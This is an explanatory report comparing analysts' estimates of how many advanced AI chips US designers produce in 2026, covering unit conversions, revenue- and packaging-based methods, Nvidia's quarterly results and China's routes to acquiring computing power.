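# How many advanced AI chips US companies produce in 2026, and how that compares with what China can acquire

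## What the estimates count

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the world's supply, and since 2022 the US government has restricted which of their chips may go to China. Policymakers therefore need to know how many advanced chips the American companies produce in a year and how much computing power China can acquire by comparison. The companies rarely publish chip counts, so analysts infer them from revenue, factory capacity, memory supply, trade statistics and court cases. Analysts do not all count the same thing.

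*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecasts that all US designers together will produce 6.89 million "B300-equivalents" in 2026. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Nvidia alone to produce 5.9 million chips that year. IFP attributes more than a third of its total to Google, Amazon, AMD and the other designers, but subtracting Epoch's figure from IFP's would leave them only about one million chips.

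The two estimates are hard to compare mainly because they use different units. Epoch estimates 5.9 million physical chips of several models, some much more powerful than others. IFP's estimate is an amount of computing power, equivalent to that of 6.89 million B300 chips.

### What a chip is, and who makes it

Even a count of physical chips depends on what "chip" means. Engineers use the word both for a single piece of silicon, also called a die, and for the finished package that holds several dies. An AI chip in the second sense contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. The HBM holds the model and sends it to the logic dies. Both sit on an interposer, usually a layer of silicon with dense copper wiring, because its thousands of short wires carry far more data than a circuit board can.

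A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, has one logic die and five stacks of HBM, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The B300 has two logic dies and eight stacks, so counting dies gives twice as many B300s as counting packages. Nvidia has used both methods. According to Epoch AI, the company announced its next rack-sized system in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting packages. Epoch and IFP both count packages.

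Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the logic dies on silicon wafers and joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a process called CoWoS. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips, even if the other stages have spare capacity.

"US production" in this literature means production of US-designed chips, wherever the factory is. IFP says so in a note and adds that TSMC makes the vast majority of them in Taiwan. This definition suits a debate about export controls because the US government claims authority over these chips even when a foreign factory makes them. It is a poor guide to what the United States could make if it lost access to Taiwan. It also doesn't measure what American buyers receive, since IFP assumes that a quarter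 of the chips China does not get go to customers in partner countries.

Some of the logic dies now come from TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the first factory there has made 4-nanometre-class chips in high volume since late 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, uses a process of that class. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the dies were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only this year.

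It is unclear how many AI chips start out in Phoenix. The most recent output figure is Apple's, and it can't be used to work out the number of AI processors. GeekRadar notes that the site is making more than 100 million chips in 2026 for Apple products such as phones, tablets and watches. TSMC says the campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month but doesn't divide them by customer. TSMC (2022) planned to start 3-nanometre production at the second factory in 2026, but the target is now the second half of 2027. Arizona changes where some dies come from but doesn't add to the 2026 totals, because estimates based on Nvidia's sales or TSMC's packaging capacity already include those chips.

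### Converting one chip into another

To add up chips of different strengths, analysts express each one as a multiple of a reference chip. The common units are the H100-equivalent (H100e) and the B300-equivalent (B300e). The multiple depends on how analysts define strength, and the two groups define it differently.

A chip can do more operations per second when each number takes up less memory, but the results are less accurate. Each number takes up 8 bits in the FP8 format and 4 bits in FP4. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100, go no lower than FP8, while its Blackwell chips can also calculate in FP4. A Blackwell chip therefore has separate top speeds for FP8 and FP4, and only the FP8 speed has an equivalent on the H100.

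The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. BIS uses the result, called total processing performance (TPP), to decide which chips need an export licence. IFP uses TPP to calculate its B300-equivalents. Epoch AI's database, *AI Chip Sales*, compares chips only on their peak rate of dense 8-bit operations, where "dense" means the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros.

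The table shows the conversion in both directions. The speeds are Nvidia's specifications as IFP lists them, in trillions of operations per second. The B300 appears twice because Nvidia rates it slightly faster in its 72-chip racks, where the product is called the GB300, than in its 8-chip servers.

| Chip | FP4 speed | FP8 speed | TPP | H100s by TPP | H100s by FP8 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
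| H100 | none | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 | 1 |
| B200, 8-chip server | 9,000 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300, 8-chip server | 13,500 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 15,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The GB300's TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, and the H100's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. By TPP, a B300 therefore equals 3.8 H100s, which is the ratio IFP uses. By FP8 speed alone, it equals between 2.3 and 2.5.

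In the B200 row, TPP agrees with the FP8 comparison because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, which leaves the product of the two unchanged. In the B300, Nvidia raised the FP4 speed by half but left the FP8 speed the same. That extra FP4 speed accounts for the whole gap between 2.5 and 3.8, and whether it should count depends on whether anyone can use it.

As of December 2025, IFP thought AI companies mostly could not benefit from Blackwell's additional FP4 speed. Industry experts told its researchers that companies were not yet using it to train models. For running models, Hopper chips can store a model in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which captures much of the benefit because memory is usually the bottleneck. IFP expected FP4 use to grow, so its December report gave results with and without the FP4 gain, whereas its October report had relied on TPP. It also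 warned against directly comparing a Blackwell chip's FP4 speed with a Hopper chip's FP8 speed, which would make a GB300 look equivalent to 7.6 H100s.

These rates at least make the two opening figures comparable. IFP converts its 6.89 million B300e into 26.1 million H100e, and Epoch converts Nvidia's 5.9 million chips into 23 million H100e, or 3.9 per chip. Epoch's average is well above a B300's 2.3 to 2.5 because its mix includes Rubin, the stronger generation after Blackwell.

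The totals now look similar, but they are in different units. Epoch AI's main text describes its measure as total processing power, while its note on method defines it as a chip's FP8 speed divided by the H100's 1,979 teraflops. On that measure, IFP's total would fall to 16 or 17 million if every chip were a B300 and stay near 26 million if none were. IFP's projection does not specify what share of the chips are B300s.

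The difference between Epoch's and IFP's estimates is larger than their choice of units can explain. IFP's total includes about 16.4 million H100e from Nvidia, measured by TPP, and measuring by FP8 speed instead could only lower that figure. Epoch therefore expects at least 40% more computing power from Nvidia in 2026 than IFP did in October 2025.

All of these are ratios of theoretical peak speeds. They leave out memory, networking and software, any of which can determine how much work a chip does in practice.

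### Made, sold, installed

The total for a given year also depends on the stage at which an analyst counts a chip. A finished chip comes out months after a factory starts the wafer. Epoch AI's model of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so memory wafers started after July add nothing to that year's output. The designer then ships the chip and books the revenue, and the buyer must install it in a data centre and find power for it before using it.

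Epoch AI aims to count chips at delivery, when they are ready to install but not necessarily running. IFP describes its estimates as "production", which it distinguishes from deployment, but its 2025 figure for Nvidia starts from revenue and so is closer to a count of sales. These differences matter mainly because output is growing quickly. IFP expected it to nearly double in 2026, and at that rate a delay of a few months moves many chips from one year into the next.

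Annual output also differs from the installed stock, which is everything delivered so far and still in service. IFP estimated that by the end of 2025 the world would have about 5 million Hopper chips and 3.1 million Blackwells, with the Hoppers supplying only 35% of the two types' combined computing power at FP8. Estimates of the stock generally don't subtract retired chips. Epoch argues that this causes little error because recent deliveries outweigh the old chips.

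A country's lead in total computing power can be far smaller than its lead in the computing power it adds in a year. IFP cites an estimated fivefold US advantage in AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, and a 31-fold US advantage in computing power acquired during 2026 if China gets no American chips at all. The second figure compares only one year's additions, not the two countries' total computing power.

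Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ran from February 2025 to January 2026, so it roughly matches calendar 2025, and most of calendar 2026 falls in fiscal 2027. Anyone who mistakes "fiscal 2026" for calendar 2026 is using figures almost a year out of date. Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, which it acknowledges is slightly inaccurate when sales are rising.

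### The other side of the comparison

Almost all the estimates are about China, although the stated goal in policy documents is to deny computing power to strategic rivals in general. US rules also restrict sales of advanced chips to other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but there are few published estimates of how many chips those countries obtain. "China" sometimes means only Huawei, which is the only Chinese designer in Epoch's sales database, while IFP adds an allowance for the others.

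China can gain computing power by four routes:

- **Making.** Chinese companies design their own chips, above all Huawei's Ascend line, and Chinese factories produce them.
- **Buying.** Chinese customers import American chips that the US government permits, such as the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules.
- **Smuggling.** Restricted chips reach China in breach of those rules. US prosecutors have brought criminal cases over attempts to ship H100s and H200s this way.
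- **Renting.** A Chinese company pays a cloud provider for time on chips that somebody else owns, often in another country. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has had access to Blackwell chips through the cloud, according to IFP.

The routes overlap. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so part of what counts as Chinese production has relied on foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or obtained illegally. Rented chips belong to the cloud provider and are usually counted in the American or partner-country total, even while a Chinese company is using them. An analyst who adds that computing power to China's total has to subtract it from the other country's.

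## Estimates from company accounts and executives' statements

Most estimates of American output start from Nvidia's quarterly revenue and work back to the number of chips. Analysts have to supply several of the inputs themselves, including the most important one, the average price of a chip, which isn't in Nvidia's accounts.

### From revenue to a chip count

The first step is to separate AI chip revenue from a company's other revenue. Nvidia's data-centre division sells chips, which it calls "compute", and the switches and cables that connect them, which it calls "networking". According to Epoch AI, compute has made up 80% to 85% of the division's revenue in recent years. Compute also includes some software and cloud services, but these brought in only about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024.

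Analysts then divide that revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, so they piece one together from its earnings commentary. For example, Nvidia disclosed that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Two quarters later, the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

Dividing each model's revenue by its price gives the number of chips, but the price varies because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells the same chip alone, in a server or in a full rack with other processors and networking equipment. Epoch cites rack prices equivalent to $44,000 to $49,000 per B200, whereas Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had put the price of the chip alone at $30,000 to $40,000. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue, and part can go to other companies that assemble the servers.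 Dividing compute revenue by the full rack price therefore gives too few chips.

The last step is to convert the chips into H100e or B300e at the rates given earlier.

### How IFP reached 6.89 million

When IFP made its estimate in October 2025, Nvidia had reported only the first half of its fiscal 2026. Compute had brought in $68.0 billion of the company's $90.8 billion in revenue, or 75%. Analysts expected total revenue of $206.6 billion for the year. IFP applied the same share to that forecast and estimated $154.7 billion of compute revenue, more than half of which Nvidia had not yet reported.

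Actual compute revenue was 5% above IFP's projection. Epoch records $111.0 billion for the first three quarters, and Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives $51.3 billion for the fourth, for a total of $162.3 billion.

To divide the revenue among models, IFP relied on a report that 80% of the chips Nvidia sold in 2025 were Blackwells and most of the rest were H100s. It had no breakdown of Blackwell sales by model, so it averaged the B100, B200 and B300 into a notional chip with a TPP of 42,667 and a price of $45,796. Sales of 2.97 million of these chips and 743,000 H100s fit both the 80/20 split and the revenue. The Blackwells account for about $136 billion of the revenue, which leaves about $25,000 for each H100.

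IFP then converted both groups to B300e by dividing their combined TPP by the B300's 60,000:

(2.97 million × 42,667 + 0.743 million × 15,832) ÷ 60,000 = 2.31 million

The notional chip is probably too weak. It gives the B100 a third of the weight, and Epoch thinks Nvidia sold few B100s.

The calculation so far covers 2025 and rests largely on reported figures, but the 2026 part is extrapolation. IFP estimated that customers had 1.02 million B300e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024. Adding the 2025 output gives 3.34 million, after rounding. IFP assumed that this stock would grow to 2.3 times its size during 2026, reaching 7.68 million, and took the difference, 4.34 million, as Nvidia's output for the year. The calculation uses no orders, factory plans or revenue forecasts for 2026. By IFP's figures, the stock grew to 3.3 times its size in 2025, so the assumption implies that the stock will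 grow considerably more slowly in 2026, although annual output still rises by 88%.

To include the other American designers, IFP divided the 4.34 million for Nvidia by 63%, its figure for Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, which gives 6.89 million. IFP reasoned that almost all American AI chips go through CoWoS and that almost all CoWoS capacity goes to American AI chips. The calculation also assumes that the other designers get as much computing power as Nvidia from each unit of packaging, which IFP considers likely, and that Nvidia's share stays the same in 2026.

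The whole 2026 estimate therefore reduces to a short formula, where *g* is the growth of the stock and *s* is Nvidia's share:

total = 3.34 million × (*g* − 1) ÷ *s*

The table shows the total, in millions of B300e, for other values of each. IFP's own result is in bold.

| Growth of Nvidia's stock in 2026 | Nvidia has 55% | Nvidia has 63% | Nvidia has 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
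| 2.3 times | 7.9 | **6.9** | 6.2 |
| 2.6 times | 9.7 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 3.0 times | 12.1 | 10.6 | 9.5 |

The total is more sensitive to the growth factor than to the share. Because the formula subtracts the existing stock, raising the factor by 13%, from 2.3 to 2.6, raises the total by 23%. If the stock had kept growing at its 2025 pace, the total would have been about 12 million.

### The CFR projection

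The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, projects that Nvidia alone will make 6.75 million physical chips (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). This is close to IFP's 6.89 million only by coincidence, because IFP's figure measures computing power and covers chips from all the American designers.

McGuire starts from Huang's statement that Nvidia would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 output. McGuire takes the midpoint, 4.5 million, and assumes 50% growth in both 2026 and 2027, which gives 6.75 million chips for 2026. McGuire calls these assumptions relatively conservative because output had just doubled. The 50% figure, like IFP's growth factor, is a judgement about the trend.

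McGuire also assumes that each new model makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. If that means 80% B300s and 20% Rubins in 2026, Nvidia's output would exceed 6.75 million B300e, because a Rubin is more powerful than a B300. That would be more than 50% above the 4.34 million IFP expected from Nvidia, even though the two forecasts look almost identical overall.

Huang's four to five million chips are probably packages, though he has also counted Blackwells by the die. In late 2025 he spoke of six million Blackwells, which Epoch halves to three million packages. If the four to five million were dies too, McGuire's starting point would be far too high. But Nvidia's compute revenue for the year works out to about $36,000 per chip if it sold 4.5 million, which is a normal price for a mixture of Blackwells and Hoppers. If it sold half as many, the average would be $72,000,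 well above even the $51,000 to $55,000 per chip that Apple reportedly paid for complete B300 racks.

But IFP's calculation implies only 3.7 million Nvidia chips for the same year, and McGuire's starting point is a fifth higher. Most of that difference comes from the price IFP chose.

### Epoch AI's sales model

Epoch also estimates chip numbers from revenue, but it does so for each quarter from 2022 onwards and gives every price a range. The table lists some of these prices, which aren't all of the same kind. The Nvidia and AMD prices are what outside customers pay and include a large profit, the Google price is what Google pays a supplier, and the Amazon figure is close to a production cost.

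| Chip | Price in thousands of dollars | What the price represents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, in 2025 | 22–30 | Paid by customers |
| Nvidia GB200 | 33–42 | Paid by customers |
| Nvidia GB300 | 38–49 | Paid by customers |
| AMD MI300X | 10–15 | Paid by customers |
| AMD MI355X | 25–30 | Paid by customers |
| Google TPU v6e | 3.4–5.0 | Paid by Google to Broadcom |
| Google TPU v7 | 9.8–14.7 | Paid by Google to Broadcom |
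| Amazon Trainium2 | about 4 | Cost to Amazon |

A typical Blackwell costs about $40,000 on these figures, compared with IFP's $45,796. Redoing IFP's calculation with that lower price and the revenue Nvidia eventually reported gives 4.4 million chips for 2025, close to the midpoint of Huang's range. The same changes raise the estimate of Nvidia's 2025 output from 2.31 million to about 2.7 million B300e and, if IFP's later steps are unchanged, the 2026 total from 6.89 million to about 7.7 million.

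Huang's later disclosures allow a more direct check on Epoch's model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped four million Hoppers and three million Blackwells outside China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, excluding the versions weakened for China, and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch took Huang's figure into account when it set its Hopper prices. The model's Blackwell count is about 15% below Huang's. Epoch suggests that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, that Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants than the model allows for, or that the model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue.

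Even the Hopper price is uncertain. Huang gave revenue of $100 billion for the four million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts attributes about $126 billion to Hopper, or about $30,000 per chip if the count is right. Rounding and revenue from server parts could each explain some of the difference.

Epoch AI publishes 90% confidence intervals where it can, and the upper bound is usually about twice the lower bound. A central estimate of one million chips would typically come with a range of roughly 700,000 to 1.5 million. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which are based on reported revenue and Huang's disclosures, and least confident in its Amazon figures.

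### Google, Amazon and AMD

**Google** buys its AI chips, called TPUs, from Broadcom, an American chip company that completes Google's design and has TSMC manufacture the chips. Google doesn't say how many it buys, so Epoch AI estimates its spending from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal 2025, of which about 65%, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Analysts attribute about 90% of that $13 billion to Google, or roughly $12 billion.

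The price takes more guesswork. Epoch adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the sale price, Google pays $12,500. If Broadcom keeps 50%, Google pays $10,000 and the same budget buys a quarter more chips. On Broadcom's earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, its chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that this share was 45% to 50% and hinted that it was nearer 60% to 65%. Epoch's central price for the TPU v7 is $12,000. One research firm put it at $8,000, while two other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000.

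The count depends even more on which chip model is assumed. Google's $12 billion would buy about 2.9 million TPU v6e chips at Epoch's central price of $4,100 each, or one million v7 chips. Google normally switches production between models quickly, so misdating the switch by a few months changes the estimated number of chips considerably.

Epoch's published account of the TPU model covers sales through the end of 2025 and gives no count for 2026. Epoch expects most of the v7's growth to come in 2026, and each v7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. The bank HSBC forecast that Google would provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. That share is smaller than in 2025, but it doesn't necessarily mean fewer TPUs, because Broadcom was adding other customers. Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside companies such as the AI developer Anthropic, so the price Google pays will no longer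 apply to every sale.

**Amazon** said in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch uses this figure as its best estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10% because "landed" could mean either delivered or running. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so the 1.4 million chips are equivalent to a little over 900,000 H100e. Epoch estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 of the chips in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025.

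Amazon's disclosure also showed that estimates based on little direct evidence can be far off. In January Epoch had estimated the total number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, 1.8 times the figure Amazon gave a month later. Epoch had used satellite images of two Amazon data centres, Amazon's statements about them and estimates of their share of all Trainium2 chips. The number of chips at the two sites was fairly well supported, but their share of the total was partly a guess. A later version of the calculation gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

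Amazon said in February that customers were already using its newer Trainium3 chip but gave no quantity. A year earlier, the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 of them in 2025. Epoch left the chip out of its totals and warned that they might be too low as a result.

**AMD**, Nvidia's nearest competitor in selling AI chips to any buyer, reports combined revenue for its Instinct AI chips and its ordinary server processors. The firmest evidence for Instinct alone is AMD's statement that sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch had to estimate Instinct's share of the combined revenue. It thinks the share fell to between 25% and 40% in the second quarter, after new export rules stopped sales to China and a new chip sold poorly. Instinct recovered in the third quarter with the MI350 series. Epoch's estimates put Instinct revenue at $3.8 billion to $5.4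 billion for the first three quarters of 2025. Its published model ends there, so it gives no AMD count for 2026 either.

These figures give a rough test of IFP's assumption about packaging. For 2025, dividing by 63% leaves 1.36 million B300e, or about 5.2 million H100e, for all the designers other than Nvidia. Amazon's 1.1 million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to about 700,000 H100e. Google's $12 billion would account for another 2.9 million, on the generous assumption that every chip was a v6e and matched an H100. AMD, Intel and the rest would have to supply the other 1.6 million. But AMD's revenue up to September corresponds to at most about half a million chips, even at $10,000 each, and Epoch doubts that Intel reached its target of 200,000 to 250,000.

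IFP probably overestimated these companies' computing power in 2025. Part of the gap may exist because chips use packaging capacity months before anyone receives them, and because Epoch's figures leave out Trainium3. In 2026, the companies' actual output could be closer to IFP's assumption, because Google and Amazon were both increasing production of stronger chips that year.

### The forecasts against Nvidia's 2026 results

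Nvidia has reported three of the four quarters of fiscal 2027, which nearly matches calendar 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported $60.4 billion of compute revenue and $14.8 billion of networking revenue for the first quarter, and announced that it would now divide data-centre revenue by type of customer. In its second-quarter release, Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion without separating compute from networking, so analysts now have to estimate the compute revenue their models depend on.

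| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($bn) | Data-centre revenue ($bn) | Compute revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 60.4 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | about 71 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | about 86 |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 130 | about 121 | about 97 |

The approximate figures assume that compute stays at 80% of data-centre revenue, as in the first quarter, and that the data-centre division keeps its 93% share of total revenue. The October results come from Nvidia. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, gives the company's guidance of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%. That guidance covers an extra week and includes no data-centre compute sales to China.

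On these assumptions, compute revenue for the year comes to about $315 billion. But networking has been growing faster than compute, and if compute fell to 75% of data-centre revenue after April, compute revenue would be nearer $300 billion. Either figure is almost double the previous year's $162.3 billion. Revenue in the final quarter could also exceed Nvidia's guidance, since the company beat its $91 billion forecast for the July quarter by 6% and its $108 billion forecast for the October quarter by 7%.

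Before 2026 began, IFP assumed a growth factor that implied Nvidia's output would rise by 88% that year. Nvidia's compute revenue is on course to rise by a similar amount, 85% to 94%, but output measured in computing power should grow faster than revenue if a dollar buys more computing power each year. In IFP's figures for 2025, a Blackwell delivered about 50% more computing power per dollar than an H100.

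In its 2025 calculation, customers paid Nvidia about $67,000 per B300e. At that price, $300 billion to $315 billion would buy 4.5 to 4.7 million B300e, slightly more than the 4.34 million IFP forecast. At IFP's quoted price of $53,000 for a single B300, it would buy 5.7 to 5.9 million. That price is probably too low for this calculation, because some of Nvidia's compute revenue pays for other server parts. If Nvidia's share is 63%, as IFP estimates, the total for all American designers would be somewhere between 7 and 9.5 million B300e. IFP's figure of 6.89 million now looks low, unless Nvidia's share was well above 63% or its prices rose faster than its chips' performance.

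Dividing revenue by each forecast of physical chips gives the average price that forecast implies. McGuire's forecast of 6.75 million chips implies $44,000 to $47,000 each, which is within Epoch's price range for the GB300. Epoch's separate forecast of 5.9 million, based on memory supply, implies $51,000 to $53,000. That is above the range but possible if Rubins cost much more than Blackwells. Revenue alone can't show which forecast is more accurate without a reliable price for Rubin.

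Rubin's share of sales also affects how much computing power the chips provide. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the new platform earned $20 billion in the October quarter, a little under a fifth of data-centre revenue. To reach a fifth for the whole fiscal year, Rubin would need to earn almost $60 billion in the January quarter, about half of that quarter's data-centre revenue. McGuire's assumption that the newest chip makes up 20% of the year's production therefore looks somewhat high, especially if each Rubin costs more than a Blackwell.

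Nvidia's product range has made the revenue method less reliable this year. In August the company said it was also producing the Groq 3 LPX, a separate processor for running AI models, and that SpaceXAI would deploy Nvidia's Vera central processors. Data-centre sales may include revenue from these products, so attributing all compute revenue to Blackwell and Rubin chips would overstate the number of those chips.

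A count based on revenue can also be too low, because it misses chips that have been made but not yet sold. Nvidia's inventory, valued at cost, rose from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. The increase suggests that production ran ahead of sales in the first half of the year, but it can't be converted directly into a number of processors because inventory includes parts as well as finished chips.

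Nvidia's longer-term projections mostly concern years after 2026. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that management now expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), up from 70%. If that applies to total revenue, and the January quarter meets its guidance, Nvidia would take in about $740 billion that fiscal year. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Some of that spending may pay for chips that TSMC starts making in 2026, but many of those chips will count towards 2027.

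## Estimates from factory capacity and memory supply

Analysts can also estimate production from how many chips the factories are able to make. This method requires figures for wafers, memory and packaging, but not a price for Rubin. Manufacturers publish few of these figures, so analysts rely on suppliers' accounts, trade reports and interviews with people in the industry.

### From wafers to finished chips

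TSMC prints logic dies on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of 850 square millimetres, the size of each of the two dies in a B300, but some are defective. According to Epoch AI, the yield, or share of dies that work, is typically 50% to 85% on advanced processes and lower for large dies. At a yield of 70%, one wafer provides about 42 working dies, enough for 21 B300s.

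Memory companies make the HBM separately. They print memory dies on their own wafers, etch vertical channels through the dies, fill the channels with copper and bond the dies into stacks of 8 or 12. A B300 has eight stacks of 12, so it needs 96 working memory dies. Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If every layer had a 99% chance of success, about 8% of 8-die stacks and 11% of 12-die stacks would fail.

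CoWoS packaging then joins the logic to the memory on an interposer. Interposers are also made on wafers, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. Larger packages take up more of each wafer. A CoWoS wafer holds 27 H200s but only 14 B300s or 8 Rubins, according to *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC's packaging yields have passed 98%. Each package that fails wastes its logic dies and memory.

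The scarcest input limits the number of finished chips, which equals the packaging yield times the smallest of these three amounts:

- good logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip
- CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer

The table applies this to one million B300s, assuming yields of 70% for logic and 98% for packaging. The logic supply figure is Epoch's estimate for 2025 for TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which includes the B300's process. The other two supply figures are for 2026 and come from the estimates discussed below.

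| Input | Needed for one million B300s | Supply in a year | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 49,000 | 2.2 million | 2% |
| CoWoS wafers | 73,000 | 1.6 million | 5% |
| HBM | 294 million GB | 3.3–4.0 billion GB | 7–9% |

AI chips compete with phones, laptops and many other products for logic wafers, but they use almost all of the HBM and most of the CoWoS capacity.

Epoch assumes that a designer sells a chip about ten weeks (plausibly 8 to 14) after TSMC finishes its logic wafer and about eight weeks (plausibly 6 to 10) after packaging begins. If output doubles every year, an eight-week lag means that factories package about 11% more chips in a calendar year than designers sell.

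### Capacity in 2026

TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates for the end of 2026 have risen. Epoch estimates 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, based on industry reports. In March, the research firm IDC (2026) gave TSMC's target as 125,000. In May, Chan and colleagues put the figure at 120,000, and in September AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report, put it at 130,000.

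Multiplying TSMC's year-end rate of 120,000 wafers a month by twelve gives 1.44 million, which overstates the year's output because capacity was growing throughout. Chan and colleagues estimate that TSMC had capacity for 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Steady growth from there to 120,000 would give an average of 95,000 a month, or 1.14 million for the year. Other packaging companies, mainly Amkor and ASE, would add about 440,000. The total of nearly 1.6 million is a little more than the 1.48 million wafers that Chan and colleagues expect chip designers to use.

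Their note divides those wafers among designers, based on interviews with Asian suppliers, and converts them to chips:

| Designer | CoWoS wafers for AI chips (thousands) | Implied AI chips in 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 725 | 9.6 (5.5 B300, 2.1 Rubin, 2.0 H200) |
| Google | 265 | 4.1 (2.3 TPU v7, 1.8 TPU v8) |
| Amazon | 100 | 1.7 (all Trainium3) |
| AMD | 75 | 0.8 (mostly MI400) |
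| Microsoft | 9 | 0.2 (Maia) |

These models add up to about 16 million physical chips. Nvidia gets another 150,000 wafers for central processors, networking and other chips. This brings its share of all CoWoS wafers to 59%, close to the 63% that IFP assumed.

IDC reports that TSMC raised its target for 3-nanometre logic wafers to 165,000 a month. Rubin and the newest Google and Amazon chips all use the 3-nanometre process. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites outside estimates of 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. It also cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026. The chips in Chan and colleagues' table would need only about 545,000 of these wafers, or 30% of the year's output if TSMC averages 150,000 a month. Some of the difference between 30% and 60% comes from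 Nvidia's central processors, whose logic wafers the Morgan Stanley table leaves out.

World HBM output is harder to establish. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI chips will need about 4.0 billion gigabytes in 2026. Epoch's September model, described below, implies a supply of about 3.3 billion. If Epoch is right, there will be enough memory for only about four-fifths of the chips in the Morgan Stanley forecast, however much packaging capacity TSMC adds.

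The tighter constraint on chip production has already shifted once, from packaging to memory. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 84% in the fourth, after TSMC had expanded it. HBM became scarcer over the same period, and the four companies' share of it reached 97% by the end of the year. One reason is that newer chips carry much more memory, with 288 gigabytes in a B300 compared with 80 in an H100.

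### Epoch AI's memory model

Epoch AI therefore based its September 2026 forecast for Nvidia on memory. It took SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers memory makers worldwide start for HBM, allowed for yields, and assigned Nvidia 52% of the output. Dividing Nvidia's share by the memory in each chip gives 5.9 million chips. Most of the forecast is B300 and Rubin chips, which both carry 288 gigabytes, so 5.9 million of them would contain about 1.7 billion gigabytes. If that is 52% of the total, world output is about 3.3 billion gigabytes of HBM.

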